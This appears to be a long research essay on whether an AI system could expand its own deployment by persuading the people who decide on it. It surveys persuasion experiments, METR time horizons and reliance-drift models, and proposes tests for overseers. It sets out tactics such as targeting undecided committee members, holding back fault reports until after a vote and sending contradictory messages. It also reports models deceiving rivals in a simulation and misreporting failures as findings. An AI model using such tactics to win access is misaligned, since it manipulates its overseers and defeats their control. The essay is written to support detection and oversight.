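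Earlier experiments had found similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. That simple instruction worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use, recasting an issue in the listener's moral terms and "deep canvassing" (a long, sympathetic exchange of personal experience).

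Those experiments also compared several other things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change to the AI system | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Picking each reply, from at least 12 drafts, with a second model trained to predict what moves people (open models) | 2.3 points |
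| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 points |

The small gain from tailoring supports the sceptics who doubt that a system would get far by learning each official's weaknesses. The last row matters more for an overseer, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. A routine update can therefore add more to a model's persuasiveness than the 3.2 points that the researchers estimate would come from a hundredfold increase in computing power. An organisation would need to test its assistant again after each update. A model's size is also a poor guide to its persuasiveness, because picking among drafts made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

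The case for this explanation has gaps. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, and a prompt that produces more facts may change a reply's tone and structure too. It is also unclear why more claims would work. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters to an overseer because asking for the three best reasons instead of thirty would prevent the last effect but do less to limit the first. Information may also change behavior less than it changes opinions. Earlier work found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action, so the AI in the donation study concentrated on what each gift would achieve.

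### People do not notice the false claims

Models also tended to make more errors when they made more claims. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. This version was also about 13 points less accurate than the older one. The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make up facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

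In the 2026 studies, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. An official's impression that the assistant has always been honest is therefore almost no evidence that its claims are accurate. Checking 37 claims from a 14-minute conversation would take about three hours at five minutes each, and it would still miss a one-sided selection of true claims.

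### When nobody has agreed to discuss the subject

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and paid American voters to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), briefly, at most once per conversation and only where the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

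The researchers asked whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, and treated the answers as votes. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, covert persuasion had a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

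The 21-point figure counts people who switched between support and non-support, while the 14-point figure from the contest against human experts measures movement along a scale, so the two are not comparable. Velez and colleagues also used a five-point scale, on which the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points. That is about 12% of the scale's length, so the two research teams found effects of similar size.

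Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even after the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, the share reached only 60%. People who did hear the argument changed their views much less than those in the open conversation, probably because a sentence or two in passing is weaker than a sustained case. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against the idea that small nudges add up, although both groups had very few such conversations, an average of 1.9 for users who gave more openings and 0.8 for the others.

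Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly higher for being biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. They trusted it as much as the control group trusted theirs. A difference that small shows up in the average of hundreds of answers but wouldn't be noticeable in any one person's. An organisation could survey its staff for this kind of change, but it shouldn't rely on complaints to reveal it.

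Other researchers had already argued that getting an audience is harder than convincing it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to anyone who would talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. At the time, chatbots were only about as persuasive as ordinary campaign advertisements. Newer models are more persuasive, but they still can't persuade people who never start a conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of these models on 19,145 people and found that they beat the advertisements.

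Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some content reaches hundreds of times more people than typical content, but hardly any message is even tens of times more persuasive than average. Tappin also worked on both of the large experiments by Hackenburg's teams, so he isn't dismissing other people's results. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect that even with AI in wide use, most people will keep reading little political news and lasting changes in mass opinion will remain difficult.

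I find this convincing about elections, but much less reassuring about deployment decisions, where the audience may be ten people who already use the system every day and have to discuss its future as part of their jobs. If a committee member asks the assistant to summarise the case for extending its own contract, it already has that person's attention, which is the hard part to get. This situation is more like the open conversation, which had a much larger effect, than like eight weeks of passing remarks. The experiment by Velez and colleagues may also understate what a capable system could do covertly, because their chatbot followed one restrained instruction, had no special training in persuasion and could not plan around a particular person or date.

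### How quickly the effect fades

Several of these researchers went back to their participants later.

| Experiment | How much later | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, a side experiment in which people discussed social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British political issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
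| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy | Five to ten months (median ten) | About 14% |

In the last of these, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had not registered this follow-up in advance and reached only some of the original participants, but the pattern held when they adjusted for dropout. In the donation study, persuasion had no detectable effect on a new choice about four and a half months later.

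This decay is reassuring about elections, because a change in public opinion has to last until the vote to affect the result. It offers less protection when members vote on giving the system more access, because the system needs a majority on only one day. A member who talks with the system on Monday and votes on Tuesday votes under nearly the full effect, and the system keeps its new access after the member's enthusiasm fades. An overseer should therefore find out how recently each member discussed the proposal with the system. Going by the table, a month without such conversations before the vote might remove around half of the effect. Delaying the vote would not help if members kept discussing the proposal with the system, and it is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

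### Officials, colleagues and the system's own case

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers who answered alone and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Officials should be harder to persuade, because they have to defend their decisions to colleagues, may know the subject well and can consult advisers who disagree. But they may also be short of time and, unlike the participants, may have asked for the system's opinion.

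Some indirect evidence suggests that firmer views move less. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute chat shifted Americans' preferences between presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, well below the figures for policy questions. However, a system might only need to make a firm opponent doubtful, since a doubtful objector may abstain or stop raising the matter. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their existing views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI argued on their side. If that carries over to committees, it would be easier for a system to make a firm objector doubtful than to make a supporter more committed.

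The evidence also has a gap on long working relationships. In the contest with human experts, persuaders and listeners were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. If trust matters in this way, having a trusted human adviser would protect an official from an AI's persuasion, while an official whose most trusted adviser is the AI would be more vulnerable to it.

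Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a short version of such a relationship. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in a row with the same AI. When they saw the correct answer after each question, they learned whether to trust it, and followed a reliable AI 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When they did not see the answers, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliable one 38%. Decisions about wider deployment resemble the second case, because people learn the right answer late, if at all.

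Five questions in one sitting is still a much shorter interaction than months of working with an AI. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides records from 770 Italians who talked with AI in four waves, which researchers can use to study longer periods. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand changed their views somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

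In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue, so the results don't show whether a system would argue for its own deployment unprompted, or how persuasive it would be if it did. People may discount advice from an AI if they realize it has a stake in the outcome, as they do with a salesman, but many people don't think of software as having interests.

### A test closer to a real decision

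*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. Participants had to commit money as well as state an opinion. The control group read cards that were as one-sided as the AI, so the comparison showed what conversation added to slanted information. Results differed by subject and country, which is a reason to test the specific kind of decision one cares about. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so counting manipulative sentences in a transcript is a poor way to estimate a system's influence.

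A test for deployment decisions could recruit people who approve software or access as part of their jobs, such as hospital administrators and procurement officers. They would first use an assistant for three months of ordinary work. Each would then judge a proposal to widen an assistant's use, for example by letting it send email without review. Some proposals would be sound, and others would contain a flaw that an independent panel considered serious enough for rejection. The researchers would assign people at random to one of these groups:

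| Source of advice on the proposal | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| None, only the written proposal | A baseline |
| The familiar assistant, with instructions to be even-handed | Shows the effect of consulting it at all |
| The familiar assistant, with hidden instructions to favour approval | Shows what a slant adds |
| An unfamiliar assistant with the same hidden instructions | Shows how much the working relationship matters |
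| The familiar assistant with the same hidden instructions, on a proposal about another company's product | Shows whether arguing for itself helps or hurts |
| A human advocate with a prepared memo | Compares the AI with an ordinary lobbyist |

The main result would be the share of flawed proposals that people approve, because higher approval of sound proposals could mean that the assistant had explained them well. The researchers should also ask participants about the proposals again after a month, and record whether they checked the assistant's claims. Participants would need to know beforehand that they might receive slanted advice, which would put them on guard and probably make the measured effect too small.

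Such a test would need many participants. Suppose people approve 45% of flawed proposals after even-handed advice and 55% after slanted advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, each judging one flawed proposal alone. Six groups would take more than 2,300 people. Testing committees of ten would take even more. If slanted advice raised the chance of approval from 26% to 50%, as in the earlier calculation, each group would need about 63 committees, or 630 people. Velez and colleagues invited nearly five million voters to get 3,160 participants, and there are far fewer officials to invite. A large government department whose staff already use one assistant could find enough people, but it would need outsiders to run the test, since the department chose the assistant and might not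 welcome the result.

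## Judging how well AI systems plan over weeks and months

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the listener, the subject and the moment, so the AI only had to make its case. A system working to widen its own use would have to make those choices itself, prepare evidence before anyone asked for it, hold back requests until they had a chance of success, and adjust when someone objected.

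An AI system's choice of whom to persuade can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose the system needs six votes from a committee of ten. Four members will certainly vote yes, three will certainly vote no, and the other three will each vote yes with probability 0.4, so the proposal has a 35% chance of passing. The system has time for three conversations, each of which raises an undecided member's probability to 0.5 but has no effect on a decided member. If the system picks its listeners at random, the chance of approval rises to 40% on average. If it picks the three undecided members, the chance rises to 50%, a gain more than three times as large from equally persuasive conversations.

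Most available tests measure how well a system finishes a long task, which is a different ability from carrying out a long plan to persuade someone. The two overlap, since both require remembering what has already failed. But an official who suspects a sales pitch may stop sharing information, warn colleagues or demand a second opinion, and a system debugging a program faces no such resistance. A system could therefore be very good at long tasks and still fail to persuade a suspicious official.

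### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

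$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the value of $t$ at which that chance is one half.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a system can run unattended. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

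In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. That increase is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or an average of one every 4.2 months, so the recent pace is slightly faster than average.

If the pace holds, the wait for any longer horizon is:

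$$\text{months} = 3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target in hours}}{27}\right)$$

A 160-hour working month is 2.6 doublings or about 9 months away, in August 2027. A 2,000-hour working year is 6.2 doublings or 22 months away, in the autumn of 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Wait for a 160-hour horizon | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
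| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 months | 27 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 5 months | 18 months |
| Doubling slows to every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by that factor in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave seven months as the long-run doubling time since 2019. The table suggests that an overseer should worry less about today's exact figure than about whether the pace will last.

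There are two technical reasons to be cautious about the pace. First, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, but nobody knows whether it still does at 500 hours. Second, estimates for the strongest models are noisy because few tasks are hard enough for them. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

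That noise can make forecasts confusing to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median guess of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess, though METR had by then added harder tasks.

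A campaign for wider deployment might also need far less than a 2,000-hour horizon. A human lobbyist who takes a year to get a contract extended may work on it for 60 hours and spend the rest of the year on other clients, or waiting. If so, the work is only a little beyond the present horizon. Continuity is the harder requirement, because the system has to pick up in June where it left off in March, and many deployed systems carry over only their notes and files from one session to the next.

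Reliability also matters, but how much depends on the plan. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance, it works about once in 1,000 attempts. A system that needs only one success in ten tries, at the same odds, fails about once in 1,000. Winning approval looks more like the second case, because the system can resubmit a rejected proposal, unless the organisation shows the record of earlier refusals to whoever considers the next request.

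### Why skill at software may not carry over to politics

METR measured its longer horizons largely on software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train a system on such tasks millions of times and reward it whenever it succeeds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works best, and warned that other areas may not have sped up as much. A political plan may take months to succeed or fail. Even if it succeeds, it may be unclear whether the plan was the reason or the budget happened to have room.

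METR's tasks are also self-contained, so a newcomer has everything needed to start. Getting an official's approval, by contrast, may depend on context that nobody wrote down, such as a quarrel five years ago. Even within software, AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

OpenAI's internal results support this caution. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how staff use AI agents for research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs, failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. The best public systems reach a similar success rate on METR tasks lasting around 27 hours.

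How much this gap matters depends on whether it is growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace. If the gap stayed at that size, AI systems would reach any given level on messy work 18 months after reaching it on tidy work. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend, but if Naam is right, the delay would be longer than 18 months.

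Todd (2026), *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, takes the opposite view. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In March 2026, for example, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding set of realistic legal work, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. On a test of judging philosophical arguments, AI would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued.

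METR's own tests of judgment fit either account. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

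Parts of politics are also easier to check than politics as a whole. A developer can measure within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's rating, and Hackenburg's team had already used a model trained on such data to choose more persuasive replies. There is no similarly quick way to score decisions about which official to approach first or how long to wait after a refusal. AI systems could therefore improve much faster at persuasion than at strategy, and one might persuade nearly everyone it talks to but still be poor at deciding which conversations to have.

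### Tests against opponents and partners

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that over six months the best models went from struggling to beat the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A player has to build up a deck over many fights and give up small gains now for larger ones later. But winning doesn't require outwitting anyone, because the enemies, unlike committee members, follow fixed rules and show the player what they intend to do next.

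Business simulations test planning over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was easy, and some models made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them.

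Anthropic then tried the same business with real customers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, the model said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. A model so easily talked out of its plans would be bad at carrying out a covert one over months, but this model is now well over a year old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

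By February 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much tougher. Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, gave it a simulated year and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance, and it set a record. In a version with rival vending machines run by other models, it organised price-fixing and sent competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself. It was planning against rivals that could respond, and its strategy involved deception that nobody had specifically requested. But the researchers set the goal, the rivals were also AI systems, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

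Negotiation tests cover a shorter period but more encounters. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other well over 100,000 times. Warm negotiators got better results overall, and dominant ones were especially good at taking a larger share of the available value. This gives overseers a reason not to expect a scheming system to sound pushy. However, the negotiators had no shared past to protect, so the competition provides little evidence about relationships that last months, in which a colleague who feels cheated can retaliate later.

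The board game Diplomacy comes closer to committee politics, because seven players negotiate in private and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first AI system to play it well in natural language. One component predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's moves, while a language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average score of its human opponents.

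For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people and examined the messages. They found that Cicero won mainly through its tactics on the board and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that an AI could outmanoeuvre people by talking to them. Researchers built Cicero for this one game, so its weaknesses don't carry over to today's general models, but an assessor who sees any system win a negotiation game should still check whether it would have won without the messages.

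### Missed findings and first attempts

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which involves gathering context and deciding what matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

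*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

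These are serious weaknesses in a strategist. A system that relies on its first attempt will keep making an argument that has stopped working. One that can't pick out the key finding may miss that the finance director, rather than the chair, makes the decision. One that overrates its own work may ask for approval too early.

But the tests held models to the standard of a skilled employee at a research organisation, and the people approving a pilot project may be easier to satisfy. The tests also gave models no reason to hide anything. The weaknesses may not last, either. Epoch removed one chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The evidence supports treating today's public models as unlikely to carry out a skilful plan lasting months, and retesting with each new model. It is weaker evidence about the stronger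 models that developers use internally.

### Telling a plan from many helpful acts

Under METR's definition of a task, solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do it in parallel without speaking to each other. Similarly, copies of a system with the same training could give 1,000 answers that each slightly favour wider use, without any contact or plan. A sustained plan differs because its later actions depend on how earlier ones turned out.

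The clearest place to look for planning is therefore the assistant's behavior after a refusal. Suppose a finance director blocks a proposal in March because of audit costs. In April, the assistant's reports to other members on unrelated subjects start mentioning savings on audits. If those members had asked about costs, or had attached a file containing the director's objection, ordinary helpfulness explains the change. If neither is true, the assessor should find out how the objection reached the assistant and why it affected those reports.

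Preparation that nobody requested is a weaker sign, because good assistants anticipate questions. It is stronger evidence when the work didn't help with the task at hand and would be useful only if someone later proposed wider deployment. A pattern of messages that fit together is also stronger evidence, such as telling a cautious member that the pilot will stay small and an ambitious one that it will lead to a full rollout. An assessor can check whether both messages could be true.

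An assistant that is only trying to be helpful should give about the best available response to each request. A plan to win wider use will sometimes require a worse response, which is harder to explain as ordinary helpfulness. For example, an assistant might find a fault a week before a vote on expanding its use and report it the day after the vote. That would be doing its job badly, and the delay would help the proposal. One late report could be a mistake, like those in Epoch's tests. But carelessness is a poor explanation if the assistant delays reporting faults only when a vote on its own use is near.

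A plan also needs something to carry it from one session to the next, such as stored notes, shared files or messages between copies. If a system has none of these, a shared tendency explains similar behavior across sessions much better than a plan does. Assessors should search ordinary documents too, because a system can leave a remark in a report that it will read again next month.

If the organisation has kept the records, an assessor can test directly whether the April report depended on the March refusal. The assessor could give the system the April request 50 times with the refusal in its memory and 50 times without it. If the audit savings appear in 30 reports with the refusal and 5 without, the refusal explains most of them. The assessor would then repeat the test with a refusal of another company's product. A system that answers both objections equally often is probably just eager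 to help, but one that answers only the objection to its own use should be investigated. The plan could still have come from a person, such as a vendor's account manager who wrote the assistant's standing instructions, so the assessor should read those instructions first.

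## Tracking how much people rely on the system's advice

An AI system gains little from persuasion and planning if people check its advice and reject the bad parts. The freedom to ignore an AI adviser, a common reassurance, can protect people less and less over a long relationship, even if they keep that freedom for every answer. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may at first compare each route with one they already know. Because the assistant is usually right, they stop checking. A year later they are still free to refuse any turn, but they follow them all and could not find the way alone.

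Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of the drift. Reliance in the model is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At a reliance of 0.3, the person does what the adviser recommends 30% of the time and what they would have done anyway the other 70%. Each message changes the figure for the next round:

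$$\text{next reliance} = (1-\delta)\times\text{reliance} + \eta\times(1-\text{reliance})$$

Here $\eta$ is how much a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a higher $\eta$. The growth term shrinks as reliance rises because there is less independent behaviour left to replace.

Suppose a person starts at zero, with $\eta = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Reliance is 10% after one round, 18.5% after two, 37% after 5 and 54% after 10. It levels off at 67%, where each round's growth equals its loss. If the reliance-building messages stop at round 10, reliance takes about 14 more rounds to fall back to 27%, a level it had passed by the fourth round. If an organisation waits until round 10 for its first review, 80% of the eventual rise will already have happened.

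These rates are illustrative, and a round could be a single question or a monthly briefing. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It is useful for working out which safeguards could work in principle, but can't predict how quickly a particular office will stop checking.

### When it pays to build reliance

The adviser in Oberman's model seeks only approval and has no aims concerning its own deployment. Approval depends partly on how useful its answer is and partly on how much people already rely on it, since people who defer to an adviser question the same answer less and rate it higher. A message designed to build reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval now but raises it in every later round. Whether it increases total approval depends on how long the relationship lasts.

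Oberman's best-known figures use slower growth than the example above. Each reliance-building message costs 0.10 in approval and, starting from zero, adds 0.01 to reliance, which doesn't fade during a session. Approval in the next round counts 95% as much as approval now. A reset returns reliance to zero at the end of each session. In a session of $n$ rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round therefore earns:

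$$\text{gain} = 0.01 \times \left(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-1}\right)$$

In a session of fifteen rounds, the gain is 0.097, just under the loss of 0.100. In a session of sixteen, the gain is 0.102. An approval-seeking adviser therefore does best to give only plain answers in a fifteen-round session, but to build reliance from the first round in a sixteen-round session. With the same numbers and no resets, it would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 47%. If approval in the next round counted 99% as much as approval now, it would continue until reliance reached about 90%.

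The result gives overseers a reason to distrust short trials. The same system, with the same rewards, could answer plainly in a one-week pilot but build up users' reliance on it over a year-long contract. However, a real system may never find the best policy, and nothing special happens to real users after fifteen questions.

### Launch checks, caps and memory resets

A review has to measure how much people rely on the assistant, and do so repeatedly. If staff mostly ignore the assistant at launch, reviewers can correctly conclude that no single answer could do much harm at that point, but this may change as reliance grows. In the model, a message can never shift the person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so every later message passes a check against that limit even while reliance climbs. Checking the content of each answer doesn't help either, because a message can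 build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level however the relationship develops. An organisation might approximate one by requiring staff to decide at least 70% of cases without seeing the assistant's advice. In the first example above, a 30% cap would take effect in the fourth round and limit how much control people could lose from then on. However, the adviser would still have a reason to build reliance up to the limit, and the cap would not undo anything people had already done on its advice.

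This matters most for irreversible decisions. Suppose an adviser recommends the same irreversible step in every round and a cap holds reliance at 5%. After 20 rounds, there is a 64% chance that the person has taken the step at least once. Such a step could be giving up the right to cancel a contract or dismissing the only staff who know how to do the work by hand. These decisions need their own protection, even when general reliance is low.

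Frequent enough resets remove the incentive to build reliance, because the system never has time to benefit from it. But this works only if a reset returns the person's reliance to its starting level. Clearing an assistant's memory leaves its user's habits in place, so a true reset might require weeks of work without the assistant. Both safeguards also make the assistant less useful, since a cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset removes helpful continuity.

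The model leaves out several things that could change these conclusions. People can use advice to form their own plan, as when a driver guesses from an odd detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. An adviser might also change what people want, which Oberman leaves for later work. Real reliance varies by task, so a single figure could hide the fact that an official checks every budget number but none of the legal advice. In the example with sessions, plain, helpful answers build no reliance, which is hard to reconcile with the driver who stopped checking because the directions were good. If accuracy alone builds reliance, removing the incentive to flatter would slow the drift but not stop it.

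### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Oberman also treats how well people do without the adviser as constant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this ability declines, partly because people are supervising AI. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare cases when a person has to take over.

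Overseers can lose both skill and attention. People who hand over a task practise it less, and newcomers may never learn it. As evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors exposed to AI in colonoscopy. They also cite early results from brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Reviewers can stop paying attention even when they still have the skill to check the work. Rest or a change of shift can restore their attention, while lost skill returns only with practice. An AI agent may ask for permission many times an hour and produce plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can read them, until its user approves requests without looking. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues describe, experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of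 what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Training could make the problem worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that a system did well. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a system trained on their approvals may produce more of them, which reviewers then check even less carefully. This could happen even if nobody intended it and the system had no aim beyond approval.

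This is a position paper, and its evidence comes largely from people using AI for tasks such as writing and programming, along with some developers' accounts of their own boredom. Those settings are very different from a committee judging a proposal for wider access. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way. That explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. The evidence is a good reason to measure overseers' skill and attention, but it isn't enough to estimate how fast either declines.

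### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, by what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

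Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% about software development. Users mostly sought this out by asking what to do or whether they were right, and then accepted the answer. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was much less common.

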